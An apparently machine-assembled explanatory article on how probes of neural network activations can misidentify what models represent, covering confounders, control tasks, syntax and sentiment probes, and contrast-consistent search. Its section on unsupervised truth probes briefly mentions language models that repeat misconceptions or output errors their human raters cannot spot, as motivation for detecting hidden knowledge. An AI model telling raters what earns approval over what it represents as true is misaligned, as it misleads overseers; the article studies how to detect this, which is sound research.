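# When probes misidentify what a neural network represents or uses

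## What does a probe measure, and what is concluded from it?

A probe is a small statistical model, most often a linear classifier, that predicts some property of a text, an image or a game from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Researchers use probes because nothing in a language model marks which part of its computation concerns grammar and which concerns geography, and a probe is an easy way to look. When a probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property. They often also draw the stronger conclusion that the network relies on the property to produce its output.

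*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers, which they called probes, at many layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure.

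### Building a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes attention modules as mainly moving information between positions, and blocks called MLPs as transforming the vector at each position separately. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations (one per token after each layer), each made up of 4,096 numbers. A researcher has to choose which of these activations to probe.

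Suppose the property is whether a sentence is true. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences with labels, y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, runs each one through the network, and stores the activation h at a chosen layer. The position is commonly that of the last token, because a model that reads from left to right has the whole sentence behind it only there. A linear probe then gives each activation the score w·h + b, where w is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

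P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and chooses w and b to make the labels in the training data as probable as possible. A simpler recipe, difference of means, needs no optimisation:

w = (average h over true sentences) − (average h over false sentences).

The probe calls a sentence true when its activation projects onto w beyond the midpoint between the two averages.

Testing has to happen on data that the probe did not see in training. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling whatever of up to 4,097 examples, barring coincidences in how the points lie, so a perfect score on the training data means nothing. For properties with two values, papers report accuracy or AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete inversion. For numeric properties such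 as a date or a latitude the usual measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean),

the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

A probe can do better on a network's layers than on the raw input even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into categories, probe error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. This suggests that the network gradually identifies what is in the picture. But the error also fell, from 8% to 2%, when they passed images of handwritten digits through an untrained network with random weights.

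### Decodable, represented, used

A high score on new data shows that the property is decodable, meaning that it can be predicted from the activations on similar data. This is a modest claim, but useful to anyone who only wants a detector. A low score shows less, because a different probe might have succeeded.

Saying that a network represents a property is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can decode it, but "represents" has no settled meaning. Barez and colleagues build a causal role into their definition of a feature, while many probing papers use "represents" and "is decodable" interchangeably. A sensible middle reading is that the activations carry the property itself, so the probe still works when the other properties that usually occur with it are absent. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may rely mainly on which word is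 present, since most words belong mostly to one category. Such a probe would be accurate, but its accuracy would only be evidence that the activations encode which word is present.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. For example, the survey includes two studies of "gender", one of which looked at noun pairs such as king and queen, and the other at biased associations in sentences about nurses. Success on the noun pairs would be poor evidence about the biased associations.

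The claim that the network uses the property is causal. It means that changing this information in the activation would change the output. Belinkov notes that early probing work largely took this claim for granted. Probing does not justify it, because the probe is trained on activations from a finished network, without regard to what the network then does with them. Information can also be present in an activation without being used. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with properties that remained decodable even though the training task did not require them.

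### What the input already contains

There is a further limit, and it follows from the fact that an activation is computed from the input and nothing else that varies. Write x for the input, h = Φ(x) for the activation and T for the property. Mutual information, I(T; x), measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about T. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(T; h) ≤ I(T; x).

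Processing an input can lose information about the probe's target but cannot add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Two different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors.

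Probing can still be useful despite this, although Pimentel and colleagues question whether it is, because information in this sense ignores how hard it is to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file shown as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could not readily see the lion in it. A network's layers rearrange information so that simple operations can extract it. The truth of "Lima is the capital of Peru" follows from the words and the facts of geography, but no linear classifier working from letter counts will learn geography from two thousand labelled sentences. If a probe on the activations gets the capitals right for countries absent from its training data, and nothing in the wording gives the answer away, the network's weights are the most likely source of that knowledge.

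This is also the best argument for keeping probes simple. Pimentel and colleagues are right that the strongest available probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. But that information is already in the input, and the interesting question is usually how accessible the network has made it. A linear probe provides evidence about accessibility only when its results are compared with those from the same kind of classifier on the raw text, from an untrained network, or from the control tasks with arbitrary labels that researchers introduced for grammar probes.

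*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) interprets a probe's score by its position between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score reachable from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score reachable from the whole input. One experiment shows how a score can mislead without them. Small transformers learned to pool the results of several studies of one effect, which requires inferring how much the studies really differ. A probe for the total weight of the evidence reached an R² of 0.64. Its score fell to 0.40 on data where sampling error dominated, because the inputs contained less information about that weight, not because the transformers' representation had broken down. Garg had designed the data and could compute the ceiling exactly, and it had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after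 it.

### A confounder in two dimensions

The commonest trouble with probes is easiest to see in an example small enough to calculate. Let t be the truth of a statement, +1 or −1, and let c be a confounder, also +1 or −1. It might be whether the statement uses familiar words. In the training data t and c agree 95% of the time, with true and false statements equally common. The activation has two coordinates,

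h = (t, 3c) + noise,

where the noise in each coordinate is independent and normal with standard deviation 1. Truth is present in this activation, in plain linear form. The confounder is merely louder.

A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. On the first coordinate, the difference is 1 − (−1) = 2. On the second, the confounder c averages 0.9 among true statements and −0.9 among false ones, so the difference is 3 × 1.8 = 5.4. The probe's score is therefore 2h₁ + 5.4h₂, and most of it comes from the confounder. The probe is right 99.9% of the time when t and c agree, but only 0.7% of the time when they disagree. Since they agree on 95% of statements, its overall accuracy is about 95%.

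Logistic regression relies less on c here. Fitted to a very large sample, it gives the second coordinate roughly half the weight of the first. It still uses c, as any classifier that maximises accuracy on these data would, because c is informative about t in them. The table compares both probes with one that uses only the first coordinate, on three kinds of test data.

| Probe | c agrees with t in 95% of cases | c unrelated to t | c always opposite to t |
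|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 95% | 50% | under 1% |
| Logistic regression | 95% | about 67% | about 35% |
| First coordinate only | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Ordinary validation tests a probe on held-out statements from the same collection, so it corresponds to the first column. A researcher who used it to choose among the three probes would discard the only one that measures truth. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a stricter test for overfitting, since nothing has been overfitted. AUROC has the same problem. On the original mix, it is 0.97 for the difference-of-means probe and 0.92 for the first-coordinate probe. A distribution shift that breaks the link between t and c exposes the problem. When the link is reversed, the difference-of-means probe's AUROC drops to nearly zero.

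The example also shows that probes with the same score can point in quite different directions, as two of them do at 95%. The same thing happens in real models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes sorting language models' failures in medicine into three classes. Trained probes reached 51.2% and directions built from contrasts between groups of examples reached 51.5%, although the two sets of directions differed markedly.

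Truth is present in this activation by construction, so a poor result in the second or third column would not prove that it is missing. A difference-of-means probe trained on data where c is unrelated to t would find it, with weights of 2 and 0. The poor result would come from the combination of probe and training data.

### Changing the activations

Shifted data can separate a property from its companions, but they leave open whether the network uses it. For that, researchers intervene on the activations and watch the output. Three operations recur:

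- Removing a direction w subtracts the activation's component along it, h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, so that a probe reading only that direction sees the same value for every input.
- Steering adds a multiple of a direction, h′ = h + αv, with α setting the strength and the sign.
- Patching runs the network on one input while replacing an activation, or its component along some direction, with the one computed for another input.

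None of these fixes a confounded probe. In the toy case, steering along the difference-of-means direction moves the confounder's coordinate 2.7 times as far as the truth coordinate. If the network's later layers use only the confounder, the output will still change as expected, and the experiment will seem to show that the network uses truth.

Probe results can be misread at different steps between the measurement and the conclusion. The label may be recoverable from the wording or format of the input, in which case the probe adds little to a word count. The probe may track something about the content that usually accompanies the target, such as how probable a sentence is or what a speaker in the text seems to believe. It may correctly identify a property that makes no difference to what the network does. A probe can also recover the state of a game or the position of a city from a network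 that still handles the game or the geography as a whole incoherently. And an activation can predict a word several tokens ahead because the current context makes that word likely, even if the network hasn't prepared for it.

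## Were probes for grammar and sentiment reading surface cues?

Around 2018, probes for grammar produced some of the highest scores in the field. One probe identified a word's part of speech correctly 97% of the time from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers that read each sentence in both directions. Others recovered much of a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Researchers reasoned that a probe that sees only one word's activation cannot work out the grammar of a whole sentence, so the network must already have done so. Other papers made the claim stronger when they cited it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, quote one that credits language models with "great abilities to capture dependency between words and syntactic structures", and note that the probing study it cited was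 more cautious.

The argument's weak point is again that most words belong mainly to one grammatical category. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tried a lookup table that gives each word the tag it most often had in hand-tagged newspaper text. It was right 89.9% of the time on new sentences. So the baseline for this task is about 90%, and only the last seven points of a 97% score require context.

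### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by memorising words. They gave every word type (every distinct word, however often it occurs) a random tag out of the same 45 tags, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. "Run" might become a number, and it would then count as a number in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task. The probe has to recover which word it has in front of it and remember the tag. They then defined

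selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For parse trees, the real task was to identify each word's head, the word it depends on. The control task assigned each word type one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer. The bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, and the multilayer probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

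| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Multilayer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | Multilayer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The two probes tag real parts of speech about equally well, but the multilayer probe can also learn nearly 93% of a meaningless tagging. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes anything beyond the identity of the word. The probe may still have found a real pattern instead of memorising the tags. Hewitt and Liang did find one sign that it used a surface cue. It often mistook singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals, apparently because of the s at the end of "Systems", and the linear probe made this mistake much less often.

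Most of the extra capacity was unnecessary. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real parts of speech fell by only 0.1 points, while control accuracy fell to 80.6%. The usual remedy, dropout, switches off random units during training, but it did not help the multilayer probes on this task. However, even after every probe was tuned for selectivity, the best multilayer probe identified heads with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe, so some information about trees may be present in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

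Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also changed which one looked best. Earlier studies had found parts of speech easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the linear probe's accuracy followed the same pattern, at 97.2% for the first layer and 96.6% for the second. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. A version of ELMo whose recurrent layers had random weights came within 0.3 points of the second layer's accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is easier to decode from layers nearer the input, and that probes rely on it there. When a bilinear probe predicted syntactic heads, however, the first layer remained marginally more selective, at 6.7 against 6.2.

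The second layer's 5.4-point advantage in selectivity comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy dropped from 71.2% to 65.2%. Accuracy on the real tags fell too. A layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify, so the advantage doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. Its probe uses prompts to the language model instead of a separate classifier, and it reached 74.5% on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would rank as the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task. In fact, they contain the word's identity, which determines its random tag.

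Random labels test for memorisation but don't detect confounders, a further limit that matters for most of the later cases. In the two-coordinate example of truth and familiar wording, a probe that reads almost nothing but the wording would do as badly on random labels as one that reads truth, so it would also look highly selective. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that a representation encodes the target property than Barez and colleagues suggest.

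### Neighbouring words

A probe can use neighbouring words as cues, as well as the word itself. A word that follows "the" is probably a noun or an adjective, so a probe that could identify the neighbours might predict the part of speech even if the network had learned no grammar. Zhang and Bowman had come across this possibility a year before the control tasks. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including translation and language modelling, and compared them with an untrained network with random weights. They also varied the number of tagged sentences used to train the probe. The table shows the probe's part-of-speech accuracy on the networks' first recurrent layer.

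| Probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network trails by only three points. It has learned nothing about language, but its random weights still mix each word's neighbours into the word's activation in a consistent way. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe, given tens of thousands of sentences, was memorising combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags. With a few hundred sentences, the probe could not do this, and the untrained network dropped below the lookup table. The gap between the language model and the untrained network was as wide on supertags, a set of 1,327 detailed labels that come close to determining the whole parse. With 1% of the data, the language model scored 83.9%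 on supertags and the untrained network 60.9%.

To check their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained further probes to identify the word a few places away. Every trained network did worse at this than the untrained one. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore cannot come from a better record of the exact neighbouring words, and Zhang and Bowman concluded that these networks had learned something about syntax. This is the best argument for the grammar probes among the early results.

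In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) repeated on BERT a test of whether probes can identify a word's neighbours from its vector. They used a separate probe for each position from three words before to three words after, and each probe had to choose among 8,282 words. The probes identified the next word correctly 62% of the time from layer 3, and the previous word 51% of the time from layer 2. The best accuracy was 24% for words two places away and 15% for words three places away. At the input layer, where the rest of the sentence has not yet affected each word's vector, accuracy was between 6% and 12%. BERT also preserved information about neighbouring words more exactly than ELMo did, and its better scores on syntax probes may have come from this information.

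They therefore proposed that anyone claiming to have found grammar in activations should first rule out the "context-only hypothesis", that the probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words. None of the usual baselines rules this out. Control tasks test memory for the word itself. An untrained network also carries information about neighbouring words, but a trained one may compress it into a more convenient form, or hold other useful features unrelated to grammar, and nobody understands either network well enough to say exactly how they differ.

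Results from BERT also cast doubt on small training sets as a remedy. If BERT's middle layers encode grammar in an accessible form, a probe should need fewer examples there than at the input layer. But on two tasks about links in the parse tree, the probe scored better at the input layer with up to 512 training examples in one task and 1,024 in the other. This may be because the probe first learns easy regularities, such as the role of "the", and these are clearest at the input layer, where the identity of each word is clearest. The result of a test with little data therefore depends on the baseline. Zhang and Bowman's trained network beat an untrained one under those conditions, while BERT's sixth layer scored worse than its input layer.

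Kunz and Kuhlmann showed that a probe could work by using neighbouring words, but not that any probe does. Their hypothesis is also hard to refute because, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out, a sentence holds as much information about its own grammar as the activations do. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest viewing activations as containing features that make a task easier or harder to learn.

### Nonsense words

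Word meaning is another cue a probe could use. In a sentence with "dog", "chased" and "cat", anyone can guess which words belong together without noticing the word order. To remove this cue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took ordinary sentences with known parse trees and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words of the same grammatical form, like Lewis Carroll's "slithy toves", which left the trees unchanged. They trained two kinds of probe on representations of ordinary sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, three transformers from 2018 and 2019, and tested the probes on both versions.

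The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, did much to spread the idea that BERT encodes whole syntax trees. It predicts how many links separate two words in the tree. In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" is one link from "chased" and two from "cat". The probe applies a learned linear map B to the activations of the two words and takes ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² as the predicted distance. The perceptron probe fits the same kind of distances, but its training rewards recovering the correct tree when the words are joined by links with the smallest total distance.

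All the scores fell on nonsense sentences. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models, though BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that had only static word embeddings and word positions. The structural probe did worse. Its score is the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. On nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

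The comparison with baselines weakens the case for the probes more than the drop in scores on invented words does. Those words are unfamiliar to the network as well as to the probe, so some drop was likely whatever the probe relied on. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the probes may be at fault rather than the models. They had too few invented words to train the probes on nonsense too, which a fair test of the models would require. But the structural probe's lead over the baselines was small even on normal text. Trees without labels or directions are easy to guess because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, and some are far more common than others. On this evidence, BERT's activations do carry some syntax that does not depend on meaning, but the original scores overstated how much.

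These experiments all used networks from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show how much grammar later and far larger models encode. The methods have lasted better than the results. Researchers still disagree about how simple a probe should be, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) settles on a hidden layer of 50 units as a compromise. Control tasks are also still used, sometimes in a sharper form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but breaks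 any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This kind of control can address a confounder only if the researcher has identified it.

### A direction for sentiment

Sentiment probes may also be reading surface cues. Most reviews that contain "wonderful" are favourable, so a probe can do well by spotting emotive words. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) decoded sentiment from activations and also intervened on those activations.

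"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" first derives a sentiment direction from sentences built on the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it", filled with either two positive or two negative words. It applies five methods to the activations at the adjective. Difference of means and logistic regression use the positive and negative labels. Two other methods use no labels. One takes the line between two clusters, and the other takes the direction along which the activations vary most. The fifth, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction along which patching changes the model's answer most. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 would mean identical directions), against about 0.02 for a random direction.

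The five directions were much less similar in their effects. Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from real film reviews and swapped the component of the model's activations along each direction between the two phrases. Swapping along the direction from distributed alignment search flipped the answer of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, in 53.5% of cases. The other four directions flipped it in 12% to 17% of cases, still far above the 0.6% for a random direction. A direction that decodes sentiment well can thus miss much of what the model uses. However, Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that distributed alignment search may push activations into states that never occur naturally.

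For the removal experiment, Tigges and colleagues used reviews with at least one comma that the larger Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half the effect of removing it everywhere.

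A comma is the same token in a positive review as in a negative one, so any sentiment in its activation must have come from other words. The model evidently uses the sentiment stored there. The sentiment direction therefore does more than mark emotive words, and a researcher who probed only those words would miss much of what the model relies on. The claim that Pythia uses a linear sentiment direction has held up well because it rests on an intervention. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which compares emotion directions with sentiment in a Qwen model, claims only that its probes can recover sentiment.

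The token position a probe reads also matters. In another experiment, one character loves parties, another hates them, and Pythia-2.8B has to complete how one of them feels about an invitation. Patching the phrases about their tastes while leaving the commas alone cut the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and patching only the commas cut it by 37%. The punctuation mattered more when the researchers put irrelevant text after each statement. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them when there was no such text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 tokens of it. A probe that works at the adjective in a short template may therefore be reading the wrong position in a long document.

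These stories are also the closest the experiments come to a mixed review, since the model has to keep two opposite attitudes apart. They are easier than a review that praises the acting and condemns the plot, because each attitude belongs to a named person. The results on real reviews do not report such mixed sentences separately.

### Negation and tone

The sentiment information a model stores at a comma could still be only a tally of pleasant and unpleasant words. Negation tests this, because "don't doubt it" contains a negative word but means something positive. Tigges and colleagues tracked the sentiment score of the negated word through GPT-2 small in 27 examples. Between the first layer and the tenth, the score changed sign in 78% to 100% of them, depending on how they found the sentiment direction. But the median size of the change ranged from 44% to 107%, so for some directions the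 reversal was only partial. The result is encouraging, but 27 short phrases is a small sample, and they did not intervene in this test to check whether the model used the reversed score.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, ran a much larger test, with 8,000 sentence pairs covering negation, sarcasm, changes of genre and other contexts. He patched one layer of GPT-2 at a time and concluded that early layers register emotive words and late layers adjust for context. The design supports this conclusion poorly, because he measured the outcome with a probe on GPT-2's final layer, and patches in the last few layers affect that probe's input most directly. Swapping a strongly positive word for a strongly negative one also had its largest effect in the last layer, although the context stayed the same.

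There is better evidence on negation in general. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. The models still often answer questions with negations wrongly, because attention in late layers favours simple shortcuts. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers disabled the attention modules responsible. The paper did not study sentiment, but if sentiment works similarly, a probe could correctly read "not good" as negative in a network's middle layers even though the network later treats it as praise.

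The strongest claim about sentiment was that a single direction mostly captures it. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama, Mistral and Gemma in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write 3,536 short texts about 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. For every matched pair, they subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive one's, then averaged these differences to get a shared direction. On held-out events, the average difference for the tones and for the audiences pointed in nearly the same direction as the shared one, with median cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. For a typical single pair, though, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

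Both results can hold because averaging cancels what is specific to one event or style. Some of what remains after removing the shared direction is ordinary variation in wording, but not all of it, since tone and audience could still be decoded from it. When Du and colleagues added the tone components to Llama's activations, judges who did not know which output was steered preferred it for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment. A single direction therefore describes what positive texts have in common well, but it leaves out most of the difference between a particular favourable sentence and its unfavourable counterpart.

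## Do unsupervised probes find what a language model knows?

Nearly all the probes described so far learned from human labels. This does little harm for parts of speech. Truth is harder, because people can only label statements according to what they believe, so a probe trained on those labels may learn human opinion, including its mistakes.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a representation of truth in a language model's activations without using labels. They were concerned that a model that imitates human writing will repeat common misconceptions, and that a model that earns high ratings from people may output errors its raters cannot spot. The model's activations might still represent the truth in these cases. They searched for it using the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true,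 because they expected few other features in a language model to obey such a rule.

### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is true. The researcher runs the model on both texts and stores the last token's activation for each, h⁺ for the "Yes" text and h⁻ for the "No" text.

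The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the last word is much easier to decode. CCS therefore normalises the activations by subtracting the average over all "Yes" texts from every h⁺ and the average over all "No" texts from every h⁻. Let e be +1 if the text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No", and let a be +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The text is true exactly when e × a = +1. Subtracting the averages removes e, which is the same for every text in a group, but keeps e × a, which varies within each group.

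A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ = σ(w·h⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w·h⁻ + b), using the normalised activations. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

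The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", because changing the signs of w and b leaves the probe just as confident and consistent. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one. This step uses labels, and it means the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the sides without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them is false, so a sentence that joins them with "and" must also be false. The side where that sentence lands should therefore be the false side.

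Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one label, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues came closer to the original aim when they started prompts with absurd answers, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and correct answers in the same place caused a similar drop, so the unfamiliar format may have been responsible. The absurd answers also lowered the accuracy of CCS, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it used activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that writes the answer.

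The method is called unsupervised, but it also needs a carefully prepared dataset. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that someone still has to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. Burns and colleagues also balanced the correct answers in every dataset, which requires knowing those answers at least roughly. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without this balance. In the notation above, the reason may be that e × a is nearly the same as e when nearly every correct answer is "Yes", so normalisation removes truth along with the last word.

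### What the loss can and cannot select

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth at all. Let f be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, for example whether q contains an even number of letters. Consider the probe with p⁺ = f(q) and p⁻ = 1 − f(q). Substituting these into the loss gives

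- consistency: [f(q) − (1 − (1 − f(q)))]² = [f(q) − f(q)]² = 0
- confidence: min(f(q), 1 − f(q))² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0.

Neither term can be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its answer to each question is ½[f(q) + 1 − (1 − f(q))] = f(q), so it answers "Yes" whenever the number of letters is even.

This proof covers probes that output only 0 or 1, but a second theorem covers intermediate probabilities. It shows that for any CCS probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss, provided the confidence loss is made symmetric. The new probe keeps the original's p⁺ and p⁻ wherever the original already gives the desired answer, and replaces them with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ elsewhere. The replacement flips the answer but leaves the consistency loss unchanged, because [(1 − p⁺) − p⁻]² equals [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]². The original confidence loss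 favours probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so a probe that can output only one constant does best at 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues made the loss symmetric by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which the replacement also leaves unchanged.

The theorems don't show that CCS would find such a probe. They allow p to be any function of the text, but a linear probe can use only what the activations represent linearly, and few networks are likely to have a direction that represents whether the number of letters is even. The probe that training finds depends on inductive biases. These are everything apart from the loss that favours one solution over another, including the prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure. These biases could favour truth, but the logic of negation is no longer a reason to expect that, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

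### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran those experiments mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and repeated most of them on two T5 models with 11 billion parameters each. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points. They also tried two standard methods on the differences h⁺ − h⁻: k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most.

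In one experiment the model read film reviews from the IMDb dataset, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, all three methods predicted the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews, and many of the CCS runs separated them perfectly. The effect was weaker on DBpedia, where the task is to name a text's topic. PCA and k-means still did well there with Chinchilla, and the T5 model given extra training to follow instructions was more resistant.

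Examples in real datasets don't end in "Banana", so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. With the instruction-tuned T5, the effect became clear only when the prompt stated her view five times.

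Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes had found Alice's beliefs, because a probe could get the same score by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. A matching word is also the more likely continuation in this set-up, so the probe may have tracked how expected the text was.

Another experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. In worked examples, she identified the topic of each text correctly except when it was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the new texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. This result is less secure than the other two. It did not appear in the instruction-tuned T5, and Farquhar and colleagues counted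 every training run, whereas Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The share of runs that matched Alice therefore doesn't show how often the original procedure would have selected such a run.

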